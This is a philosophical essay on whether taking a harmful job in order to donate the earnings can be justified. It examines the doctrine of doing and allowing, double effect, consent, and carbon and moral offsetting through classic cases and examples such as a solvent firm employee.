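Most people think it matters who causes a harm. They would not excuse a lawyer for ruining ten families just because she rescued ten others. Philosophers usually introduce this idea with a story called Transplant, which Judith Jarvis Thomson put into its standard form in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). A surgeon has five patients who will die today unless they get new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said it would be wrong to operate on him anyway.

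MacAskill, in *Doing Harm Through Law?*, considered whether a harmful job is like this. His example is a corporate lawyer who works for a large drug company, stops other firms from making cheap generic medicines for the poor, and gives much of her salary to charity. Like the surgeon, she acts against some people's interests and helps a larger number. MacAskill thought the two cases differ because the lawyer doesn't intend the harm. But he treated as reasonable the common view that a harm weighs more heavily against an act than an equal benefit weighs in its favour. The argument against her job rests on that view, and it can be put in three steps:

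1. Causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal harm.
2. Someone who takes a harmful job causes harm, whereas someone who declines it only fails to prevent the harm that her donations would have prevented.
3. So it takes more than an equal amount of good to justify taking the job.

Philosophers call the opening claim the doctrine of doing and allowing. It doesn't quite support the conclusion by itself, because a worker who takes the job and donates also actively saves people. Suppose the job takes 30 healthy life-years from strangers, the donations save 40, and any harm a person causes counts double. The harm then counts as 60 and outweighs the benefit of 40. But if any good a person does also counted double, the benefit would be 80 and the worker should take the job.

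Shelly Kagan noticed this gap. MacAskill and Mogensen filled it on behalf of non-consequentialists in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019) by adding that reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons for giving an equal benefit. They also argued that a benefit doesn't count for more because you provide it yourself. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or give it to someone else who can reach five people and save them all. You should obviously give it to the other person, even though you then save nobody yourself.

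### Other asymmetries between good and bad

People who say that harm counts for more than good may instead mean that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a person's suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no comparable call to make a contented person happier. This view compares outcomes regardless of what causes them, so it applies equally to suffering from a landslide and suffering from a swindle. It gives Sophie no reason to refuse a harmful job if her donations relieve more suffering than her work causes.

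Seana Shiffrin (1999) drew a different contrast in an article about whether creating a child can wrong it. She compared harm with what she called pure benefits, which improve the life of someone who was not in need. In her best-known example, a rich man who cannot land on a neighbouring island drops gold bars on it from his plane. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold, worth millions, and may be glad of it, but Shiffrin thought the rich man had still wronged him. A rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save his life does nothing wrong, because he prevents a worse harm. Her contrast would count against a tobacco executive who endows an opera house, but much less against one who buys mosquito nets, since the nets prevent deaths.

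Omission bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. In an experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), participants read about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make the opponent ill. He either recommends the dish or says nothing when the opponent is about to order it. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, although the player's aim was the same in both versions. The experiment measured how people judge, and someone can have this tendency while believing it is a mistake.

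Some critics suspect that the moral doctrine is just a bias of this kind. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the experiments, in which participants imagined a disease that threatened 600 people. When one option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 per cent chose the same option when it was described as "400 people will die". People evidently dislike a loss more than they dislike missing an equal gain. Killing may seem worse than letting die only because people see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain.

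Frances Kamm answered with a case in which everyone faces a loss. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone who has not had anti-venom. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital to get it, and can arrive in time only by driving over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Driving over that person still seems wrong. The framing of losses and gains therefore cannot fully explain this judgement, although the example doesn't show that the judgement is correct.

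Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that moral disapproval affects whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already despises bankers may therefore be too quick to say that a particular banker causes harm rather than allows it.

### Duties, rights and what belongs to a person

W. D. Ross gave an early and influential defence of the doctrine in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one conflicts with it. He separated the duty not to injure others, which he called non-maleficence, from the duty to do good, and thought the first was generally stricter. He thought it was usually wrong to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. Someone who earns to give in a harmful job is much like the thief who gives alms. Ross offered no deeper reason for ranking the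 duties this way, because he thought people could see on reflection that the ranking was right.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) distinguished negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties to give aid. She thought there was surely something wrong with people in rich countries who let others starve in India and Africa, but wrote that it would be nonsense to pretend this was morally the same as sending them poisoned food. In her view, negative duties usually outweigh even the strictest duties to help, so parents may not commit murder even to feed their children.

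One of Foot's cases resembles industrial work. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. The doctors would not want him to die, and his death would be of no use to them. Foot still thought this choice was morally different from giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, because making the gas would injure one patient in order to aid the others.

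Foot also mentioned merchants who knowingly sold poisonous oil for cooking, and wrote that earning a living clearly doesn't justify causing innocent people's deaths. A worker who gives away most of her pay has a better purpose than the merchants, so this remark does not settle whether her work is justified. Foot also left open the possibility that a large enough benefit could justify injuring someone.

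Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to explain why duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. He asked what would follow if people were allowed to kill a man whenever others stood to gain more than he would lose. The man would have no real say over what happened to him, and would be safe only when the total of gains and losses happened to favour him. His body would be "not in any interesting moral sense his", but would in effect belong to the community, to use as it thought best. On this view, a chemical firm that damages its customers' lungs to pay for malaria nets treats those lungs as a public resource.

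Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn's defence was odd because he had not shown what is special about rights against being harmed. A person might also have some say over his body if others had to respect only his rights over its upper half. That rule would be arbitrary, and Howard-Snyder thought Quinn had given no better reason for his own.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tried to explain why causing harm may weigh more than failing to help. She began with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a man who cannot escape. Bob could stop it by parking his car in the way, but he drives on to the hospital and the boulder kills the man. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road. Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls downhill and kills the man. Most people think Bob may keep driving but may not push the boulder.

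Woollard explained the difference by looking at the chain of events that leads to the death. Bob's push is part of that chain if he pushes the boulder, whereas the absence of his car if he drives past is only a background condition, like the absence of a wall. She then linked this difference to ownership. A body or a car belongs to someone only if that person's needs and wishes count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it. Other people's actions can intrude on it by damaging it, and their needs can intrude on it if morality requires the owner to use it for them. Genuine ownership therefore requires both rules against causing harm and some freedom not to help.

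This freedom matters because people who decline a harmful but lucrative job also leave somebody without help. In the 3:16 interview *On doing and allowing harm*, Woollard says she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, and perhaps no strong reason against it, but nobody can demand that she justify staying at home. Elizabeth Anscombe made a stronger claim in a short reply printed after Foot's essay. She thought a doctor who gives all of a scarce drug to one patient who needs it does not wrong the five others it could have saved, because none of them can say the doctor owed it to him. By the same reasoning, if Sophie becomes a charity doctor instead of a rich donor, none of the people her donations might have saved can complain that she wronged them. Many people will find this too lenient, since the number of lives at stake surely gives her some reason to prefer the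 lucrative job.

Woollard's defence applies better to some harmful jobs than to others. Toxic fumes damage people's lungs, which belong to them. A speculator who pushes up the price of wheat may leave a poor family hungrier, but the family never owned the wheat or had a right to buy it at last year's price. If the speculation is wrong, the reason may have to be unfairness or the size of the harm.

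### Two drownings and a demand for reasons

In 1975 James Rachels published the most famous attack on the doctrine. He described two men, Smith and Jones, each of whom will inherit money if his young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels expected readers to agree that Jones is just as bad as Smith. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that most killings seem worse because of other things, such as the killer's motives.

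The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Scott Hill argued that the cases are not properly matched, because Jones could kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith had no chance to let him die. Hill added a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him instead of leaving him to drown. Hill thought this man was worse than both Smith and Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Kamm imagined that killing the man responsible could bring the boy back to life. She thought it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones.

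Quinn's reply is more convincing, because he accepts what most people feel about the two men. He held that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two acts with no justification can be equally bad. For example, the police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but a police break-in for no good reason is at least as bad as a burglar's. Smith and Jones have no justification, so we cannot learn from their cases whether killing needs a stronger one than letting die. People who take harmful jobs in order to donate do offer a justification, and the doctrine is about how good it has to be.

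Kagan rejects the doctrine, but he objects to Rachels's argument against it. The argument assumes that if the difference between killing and letting die matters anywhere, it must make the same difference everywhere, as though moral factors simply added together. They might instead multiply each other, or matter only in certain combinations. If Kagan is right, we can't correct a calculation of net good just by multiplying every caused harm by the same number, because the right multiplier could vary from case to case.

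Thomson raised a different difficulty for the doctrine. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thought the bystander may turn it, and concluded that killing one is not always worse than letting five die. This is consistent with the doctrine, which is only that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Kamm tested the doctrine by putting five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it, but clearly he must leave it.

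In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. She imagined that he could also turn the trolley onto himself. Few people would do that, and she argued that someone who wouldn't sacrifice himself has no right to sacrifice a stranger. She compared turning the trolley to stealing someone's wallet to give the money to charity. William Fitzpatrick objected that no one is morally required to make so extreme a sacrifice, but there is still a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. Thomson's test is nevertheless a good one for people considering harmful work. For example, a chemist who would not breathe harmful fumes herself to fund her donations has reason to doubt that she may expose her customers to them.

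In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan challenged the whole distinction between causing and allowing harm. He demanded an account of it that matches our judgements about cases and shows why the difference should matter. The simplest account is that a person causes a harm if it would not have happened without them. Howard-Snyder gave the counterexample of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The simple account therefore implies, absurdly, that Franz merely allowed the death. It also implies that perfectly replaceable workers only ever allow harm.

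Jonathan Bennett proposed that a person causes a harm if most of the ways they could have moved at the time would have avoided it. Pouring salt on a slug kills it, because nearly anything else the person might have done would have spared it. Failing to lift a slug out of the path of a car lets it die, because most other movements would also have left it there. But it is hard to see why the number of possible movements should matter morally, and Bennett himself concluded that it does not.

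Woollard's account is probably the best answer to Kagan, since it uses the same idea of intrusion to explain both what causing harm is and why it is worse. But a review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that her theory seems unable to account for some clear cases of causing harm. Samuel Scheffler thought that the distinction could be defended without settling its exact boundaries. He argued that anyone who tries to live by moral rules already takes special responsibility for what they do, because regulating one's own conduct is itself something one does rather than allows. This makes it plausible that we need such a distinction, but it is little help to a worker whose job lies near the boundary.

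### Workers who make harm possible

Many employees of harmful firms are near the boundary between causing harm and allowing it, because other people decide what the firm sells and other people use it. Foot distinguished four ways of being involved in a harm: starting the events that lead to it, keeping them going when they would otherwise have stopped, removing an obstacle that was holding them back, and failing to step in. She counted the first two as causing harm and the third, which she called enabling, as a kind of allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put enabling in a category of its own, arguing that people should sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it.

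The firm that offered Nadia a job sells a solvent that damages its users' lungs. The first of three employees to consider is the designer, who chose the ingredient that does the damage. An unbroken chain of events connects her work to the injuries: the ingredient evaporates, customers breathe it in, and it scars their lungs. The directors decided to sell the solvent and customers decided to use it, but the customers did not know about the danger and so did not choose the harm. The designer causes harm on almost any account, and the argument against harmful jobs applies fully to her.

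The accountant is harder to classify. Suppose he arranges a loan for a second factory. This resembles one of Foot's own examples of enabling, giving someone money that allows him to get back on his feet. But if the firm would have gone bankrupt without the loan, the accountant seems to be keeping the harm going, which Foot counted as causing it. Woollard complained that Foot never explained how to tell enabling harm from sustaining it. If the accountant also hides payments to injured customers that would have alerted the safety regulator, he takes away a protection the public was entitled to. Woollard would probably say that he then causes harm, just as Bob would if he drove away the victim's own car while it was shielding the victim from the boulder.

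The cleaner's work would be the same in a hospital. If she stopped, the offices would get dirty, and production might eventually suffer a little. She removes no obstacle that was protecting anyone, and whatever she adds to the harm depends on many later decisions by managers and chemists. She probably at most enables the harm, and only slightly. If she gives part of her wages to charity, there is little objection to adding up the good and the harm in the ordinary way.

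Under Barry and Øverland's ranking, the designer should give up the most to avoid her part in the harm, the accountant less, and the cleaner least. But the ranking is based on how a harm comes about, not how large it is. An accountant whose loan doubles the firm's output may add far more lung disease than a designer who replaces one harmful formula with another. He could therefore have a stronger reason to quit than she does, even if he only enables the harm.

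The lawyer who stops the sale of generic drugs is also hard to classify, because she injures nobody directly but blocks medicine that other firms would have supplied. Jeff McMahan discussed a similar case, in which a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away. Most people would say that the enemy kills him. But if a man stops his accountant from giving a tenth of the man's income to a starving village, he only fails to help, because the money is his. So the lawyer's position seems to depend on who has a right to the drug. If the patent gives her client a moral claim to it, she is helping the company to withhold aid. If the patent laws are unjust, as MacAskill supposed, she is causing harm by blocking other people's aid, as the enemy does.

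Some philosophers think that a harm is less a person's own doing when it results from someone else's free choice. In *What have I done?* (2013), Sophie Grace Chappell contrasted terrorists who kill hostages with the authorities who refuse to pay the ransom. She also discussed Thomas More, who resisted Henry VIII although he knew that his children would probably lose their father as a result. It would be wrong to say that More, and not the king, took their father from them.

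MacAskill and Mogensen argued that a supplier can still count as doing harm, rather than allowing it, despite the choices other people make. They described an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that he will use them to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. They thought the trader should refuse, and that this is easiest to explain if the sale counts as causing harm. Chappell's examples don't conflict with this, since More and the authorities refused to do something, whereas the trader hands over the guns. But the case doesn't prove that the trader causes the deaths, since he may instead be complicit in them, which would be enough to make the sale wrong.

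The case is also hard to reconcile with MacAskill's earlier defence of Sophie, the petrochemical engineer. If the harm gives Sophie no reason to refuse the job, because a replacement would do the same harm, then it gives the arms trader no reason to refuse the sale either. MacAskill could reply that he and Mogensen were setting out what non-consequentialists ordinarily believe. But he meant the Strong Claim to persuade non-consequentialists too, and anyone who thinks the arms trader should refuse will want to know why Sophie has no reason to.

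### Whether the doctrine would forbid almost everything

MacAskill and Mogensen used the arms trader in a larger argument against the doctrine. They call it the paralysis argument because it seems to show that people who give extra weight to causing harm should do as little as possible.

The argument begins with the effects of ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm, out of some 200 million, fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. That child will grow up and affect other people. American motorists have three or four road accidents in a lifetime, on average, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. As the changes spread through later generations, the trip will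 lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It will also prevent many deaths, and nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

Someone who thinks that causing harm counts for more than doing good can't treat these unknown harms and benefits as cancelling out, as a consequentialist can. MacAskill and Mogensen compared the shopper to a person with a pair of magic dice in a sealed box. If she shakes the box, she gets a dollar, but a low roll will save somebody's life and a high roll will kill somebody. On the usual non-consequentialist view, she should leave the box alone, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. If the shopper stays at home, she merely allows the accidents that happen.

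This reasoning would rule out far more than harmful jobs. Sophie could not become a charity doctor, since each child she saved would grow up, drive, have children and change the future in countless ways. MacAskill and Mogensen intended this conclusion to be absurd and took it as a reason to think some part of the usual view is wrong.

Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that MacAskill and Mogensen deny that doing good has a special significance to match that of doing harm. If they are right, unforeseen good may not make up for unforeseen harm. James Lenman suggested ignoring effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen replied that there is no sensible level of probability below which a harm stops counting. Suppose pressing a button would bring someone a small benefit, with a chance of killing one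 person that falls just below the chosen level. If she learns that it would instead kill a million people with the same probability, she obviously has to reconsider.

Other replies question whether such distant harms count as something a person does. The chain of events is so complicated that one of its links may be a mere absence, and on Woollard's theory that could mean the shopper only allows the harm. But MacAskill and Mogensen imagined a stage magician with a machine that will kill a man in the front row if you press its button. If you pressed it, you would kill him, even if the machine were so complicated that nobody knew how it worked.

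A person can also cause harm by keeping still. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have done more than allow her to die. So sitting at home might not be as innocent as the argument assumes. MacAskill and Mogensen said they were not entirely sure about this, but they thought that such cases were unusual and that inactivity normally counts as allowing harm.

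Their own solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for instance by working to prevent an engineered pandemic that could wipe out humanity. The expected good of such work is on the same scale as the unforeseen harm, so it could justify acting. But no other kind of action would be justified, and they accepted that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Non-consequentialists who adopted this solution could hardly go on criticising consequentialism for demanding too much, as they often do.

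A less drastic solution is to limit the doctrine to acts that raise someone's risk. A stranger's shopping trip gives nobody more reason to fear death, since it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. Charlotte Unruh defends a reply of this kind in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). This limit sensibly separates harmful jobs from ordinary ones. The designer's work raises the risk of lung disease for people who use the firm's solvent, and an oil company's emissions raise the risk of flooding for people in low-lying countries. The charity doctor's remote effects do not raise anyone's risk in this way.

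MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply and rejected it because of one of Kamm's cases. A town can buy an ambulance that automatically keeps going when braking for a pedestrian would lead to the deaths of more people on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance makes everyone safer. They thought using it would still be wrong. People may well disagree, since each resident has a good reason to vote for the ambulance, and a town that rejects it can expect more deaths.

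Franz, the torturer whose colleague would have taken his place, is a harder case for the risk-based reply. If we measure risk by what would have happened without him, Franz adds nothing to his prisoner's danger, and the doctrine would no longer count his act as especially hard to justify. The same would be true of a replaceable designer. To avoid this, a defender of the reply has to compare the victim's risk with the safety the victim had a right to, not with what someone else would have done to him.

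## Harm that is a side effect, consented to or made up for

Even people who think causing harm is especially hard to justify find some harms easier to outweigh than others. A city runs ambulances to save lives, though it knows that one of them will eventually knock somebody down. A dentist hurts patients who have asked for treatment, and a driver who dents a parked car can pay for the repair. Someone with a harmful job may similarly argue that she does not intend the harm, that the people she harms accepted it, or that her donations make up for it.

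### Aims and side effects

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause on purpose. Neil Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, lists four conditions: the agent's goal is good, the means are at worst neutral, the agent does not intend the bad effect, and the bad effect is in proportion to the good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a milder version, in which a benefit can be large enough to justify a harm as a side effect but too small to justify it as a means. The milder version is more useful for judging jobs, because under it enough good might justify even an intended harm.

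Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two bombers. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory to end a war sooner, knowing the explosion will kill civilians who live nearby. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. If the civilians were all away that day, the tactical bomber would be relieved, but the terror bomber would have failed. The bystander in the Trolley case is like the tactical bomber, because the five would still live if the man on the side track got out of the way.

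MacAskill used both cases to defend a speculator who donates her profits but whose trades make the price of wheat swing, which hurts poor people. She doesn't want anyone to go hungry, and she would switch to a harmless job if it paid as well. If she avoids the most damaging trades, and so does less harm than the trader who would otherwise have her job, MacAskill thought she was like the bystander, because she redirects a threat towards different people and makes it smaller. That is a reason to take the job even if it pays no more than a harmless one. If she does at least as much harm as that trader, he compared her to the tactical bomber, and her donations must do much more good than her trades do harm. A non-consequentialist would not let the bomber kill 100 civilians to save 101, even as a side effect. 80,000 Hours suggests that benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough in such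 cases.

Neither comparison is exact. The trolley is already rolling when the bystander arrives, whereas one more trader may add to the total amount of speculation. The tactical bomber's raid shortens the war by itself, but the speculator's trades don't help the poor until she decides to give the money away, and by then the harm has happened.

MacAskill's real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argued that any objection to harmful jobs has to explain why people admire Schindler, and he thought this would be extremely difficult. It seems easier than he supposed. Schindler was protecting particular people from murder in an emergency, and he sabotaged the harmful work by deliberately running the factories inefficiently, whereas few traders do either.

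The hunger that the speculator's trading causes is a side effect, even though she earns nothing unless she trades, because she depends on the trading and not on the hunger. We can test this as we did with the bombers, by asking whether her plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. If a government gave poor families enough money to keep buying bread whenever the price rose, most of her trades would be just as profitable.

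Other workers fail this test. A trader who buys up the available wheat to make millers pay her more gets her profit from their loss. The drug-company lawyer who keeps generic medicines off the market is a harder case. She needs patients to go without the cheap medicine, because if they could get it, her client would lose sales and her work would have failed. But she doesn't need them to be ill for longer and would be glad if they all recovered, and MacAskill thought that she does not intend the harm.

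Whether the lawyer intends a harm therefore depends on how narrowly we describe her aim, and a narrow enough description would excuse almost anyone. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Quinn accepted that some acts the doctrine should condemn are not strictly cases of intentional harm. He asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The terror bomber does, and so does the lawyer, whose client profits because patients have nowhere else to go. The speculator does not, because the same trades would be possible if the poor families did not exist.

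Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon rejected the doctrine because they thought intentions bear on how we should judge a person, not on whether an act is permissible. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to answer that it depends on his intentions. He needs to know what the raid would achieve and whom it would kill. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon explained the difference between the two bombers without mentioning their intentions. An attack that will kill civilians can be permissible if it destroys something of military value, and the terror bomber's attack doesn't.

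The objection is persuasive when applied to jobs. Suppose two traders make identical trades, but one never thinks about the poor and the other feels sorry for them. A family that can no longer afford bread because of these trades has the same complaint against both. If the second trader's work is easier to justify, it must be because of something she does, such as donating. Defenders of double effect can agree that sorrow is no excuse. Delaney holds that the terror bomber acts impermissibly even if he regrets the killings, because the doctrine concerns his plan and not his feelings.

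A worker's plan also affects what she does later. Someone who doesn't aim at harm will look for less damaging trades and leave for a harmless job with the same pay. A trader who never looks has a weak claim to MacAskill's defence. Even when a harm is clearly a side effect, it may still be unjustifiable, as Foot thought about the lethal fumes released by making the hospital's life-saving gas.

### What people agree to

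If you win money from a friend at poker, she is worse off, but you have done nothing wrong, because she knew she might lose and chose to play. 80,000 Hours gives this example to show why consent matters. If you cheated, she did not consent to her loss, because she agreed to a fair game. If she is addicted to poker, she may fully understand the odds and still be unable to give true consent. So people need to know what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse, and their consent covers only what they agreed to.

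Suppose Omar plays online poker for a living and gives half his winnings to charity. Most of his opponents lose money they had set aside for an evening's entertainment, but a few play until morning and have started to borrow. If those few supply most of Omar's income, he can't defend his work by saying that the typical player consents, because the money he donates comes mainly from people who may not. He could avoid these players, but he would lose much of his income.

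80,000 Hours thinks that benefits need not exceed harms by nearly as much when the people harmed have consented. It adds that some non-consequentialists might allow an arrangement that leaves everyone worse off if everyone agrees to it. Consequentialists can also give consent some weight as evidence, because people usually know their own interests, and an informed person who accepts a risk probably expects to gain from it. That evidence is weak when the person is desperate, addicted or, like many new smokers, very young.

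Consent also has to come from the people who bear the harm. Two traders who sign a wheat contract accept the risk of losing money to each other, but the families who buy bread have not agreed to any risk. Customers who buy the solvent from Nadia's firm do not know that it damages lungs. A warning on the tin would help them, but it would do much less for an apprentice who has to breathe the fumes in someone else's workshop.

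Some work seems wrong even though everyone involved consents and gains. Suppose a factory owner pays a seamstress $4 a day when her next best job would pay $3, and makes $15 a day in profit from her work. 80,000 Hours says that an arrangement may be exploitative if one side is much more powerful and takes a disproportionate share of the gains, and that this is one reason many people object to sweatshops. But the seamstress is better off than if the factory had never opened, and her extra dollar counts as a benefit in the formula for net good. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer asked how hiring someone on poor terms could be worse than not hiring them at all, which nobody would call exploitation.

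One answer is that people who do business together owe each other fair terms, which they don't owe to strangers. If so, the owner cannot justify the wages she pays by giving the profits to a malaria charity. Suppose a fair wage would be $8. Then $4 of each day's donation is money she owed the seamstress, even though the charity may well do more good with it than the seamstress would.

### Catching the brick

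Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, distinguished two kinds of duty that explain this case. We owe duties of justice, such as the duty not to harm, to particular people, who can complain if we break them. Duties of goodness are duties to improve the world, and we don't owe them to anyone in particular.

Broome applied the distinction to carbon emissions. On a very rough estimate, a person in a rich country emits enough in a year to shorten other people's lives by a day or two in total. Offsetting those emissions, for example by paying for trees that absorb the same amount of carbon dioxide, would cost a few hundred dollars. For the same money, a charity could cure someone of tuberculosis and extend that person's life by years or decades. So if we had only duties of goodness, we should keep emitting and give the money to the charity. Broome thought that justice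 nevertheless requires us to reduce our emissions to zero, and that offsetting is a good way to do it. He considered offsetting "a way to avoid harming in the first place" rather than a form of compensation, because a person who offsets everything adds nothing to the atmosphere.

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, distinguished several things that people call offsetting. They imagined that Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it, he prevents the harm and Gemma has no complaint about her foot. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he gives her compensation that he owes her, but he has still wronged her. If he instead gives the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF, which helps children, he does nothing for her. A worker who damages strangers' lungs and buys malaria nets is like Hiroki giving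 to UNICEF.

John and colleagues denied that carbon offsetting is like catching the brick, because the weather is chaotic. A flight over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo in June each change the later course of storms and droughts, and the changes do not cancel out. As a result, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, while others will be saved. John and colleagues compared a passenger who offsets a flight to Marvin, an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths.

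In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson argued that offsetting usually helps different people from those the emissions harm. He concluded that money for offsets would do more good elsewhere. An average American could offset a lifetime's emissions for about $6,000, which would save at most seven years of life. The same sum could be expected to save at least one child from dying of malaria, adding more than 57 years of life.

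Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, replied that what matters is whether anyone's risk goes up. Suppose a ball will be drawn from a bag to decide which of a hundred people will suffer a harm, and you shake the bag first. You very probably change who suffers, but you don't raise anyone's risk. They thought that emitting carbon and then removing the same amount is like shaking the bag, if the removal happens soon enough. They calculated that removing the carbon a year after it is emitted reduces the expected harm from a lifetime's emissions from about six months of lost life to about four hours.

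In another of their examples, Meg's motorboat leaks a toxin into a river that people downstream drink from. She also runs a machine that removes the same amount from it, so nobody's risk rises. Greg pollutes one river and cleans another. He has made the people on the first river less safe, and it is hard to see how benefits to people on the second could justify this to them. Someone who donates profits from a dangerous solvent to malaria charities is like Greg.

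John and colleagues thought that looking only at risk would excuse too much. Carolina, a mercenary, fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still acts wrongly. They saw no principled way to condemn Carolina while excusing the airline passenger. But the doctrine of double effect provides one, since Carolina fires in order to kill and the passenger only wants a holiday. We can test this with a wedding guest who fires into the air for fun and hands out helmets to everyone below. If the helmets make each person as safe as before, he seems foolish, but much less wicked than Carolina.

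### Credit for stopping somebody else

People in harmful jobs sometimes say that they keep a worse person out of the job. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, discussed a similar excuse. A boater pays his neighbour Ned not to go out on the river, then goes out himself and releases as much toxin as Ned would have. The people downstream face the same risk as if the boater had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity thought that he still acts wrongly. In their view, he must compare the river with how it would be if neither he nor Ned went boating. He also cannot offset his pollution by removing a risk that he was already obliged to remove. For example, if the townspeople have hired him to clean the river, cleaning it does not entitle him to pollute it again.

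These rules would count against MacAskill's petrochemical engineer, who takes a job that a less careful engineer would otherwise have taken. She is in much the same position as the boater with Ned, so she would get no credit for preventing the emissions her replacement would have caused.

People disagree about such cases. In *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell discussed a polluter who pays her neighbour not to dump his waste and then dumps her own, ruining a farm. Chappell argued that the neighbour, who dumped nothing, is responsible for the damage.

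Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, took a position in between. He imagined a river that already holds 1,000 units of toxin. The boater will add 100, and so will Ned unless somebody stops him. The boater can spend $100 on removing 100 units, which leaves 1,100 in the river. Or he can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend the other $50 on removing 50 units, which leaves 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule allows the first plan and forbids the second, although it is better for everyone downstream. Berkey concluded that the boater may count stopping Ned toward making up for his own pollution, but must still spend as much as it would cost to remove all his own toxin, because other people's bad intentions should not make it cheaper for him to pollute.

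Berkey's rule is better for the people downstream. It also suggests that a worker who keeps out somebody worse can count this in favour of taking the job, but should still do just as much to make up for the harm she does herself.

### When the harm pays for the donation

Foerster asked in *Moral Offsetting* whether a good act can ever make a separate harmful act permissible. His example is Jeff, who used to be a vegetarian. Jeff works out that a year of eating meat harms animals about as much as a $200 donation would help them, so he starts eating meat and gives an extra $200. Foerster called this moral offsetting because it meets three conditions. Jeff's meat-eating does harm even though he donates, he could donate without eating meat, and he donates to make up for eating it.

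Jeff's excuse looks weak because he could donate without doing the harm. Foerster contrasted him with someone who has to step on a bystander's foot to reach five people in danger. That person couldn't rescue them any other way, so the rescue is the reason for stepping on the foot and not a separate good deed. Jim, who can save nineteen captives only by shooting one, is also not offsetting a harm.

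A person who donates from a harmful salary may be more like the rescuer than like Jeff, but only for the money that she could not have earned harmlessly. John and colleagues noticed such cases and suspected that they were choices of the lesser evil, not real offsetting. Suppose that Nadia, who would give away $11,000 a year from her job at the solvent firm, could give $8,000 from a job that hurts nobody. Only the other $3,000 a year then depends on the harmful job, and it buys about 27 healthy life-years. Her taking the solvent job loses 16, so it still does more good than the harmless job, but by 11 healthy life-years instead of the 84 in her net good. If the firm could not have replaced her, the loss would be 40 and the harmless job would be better.

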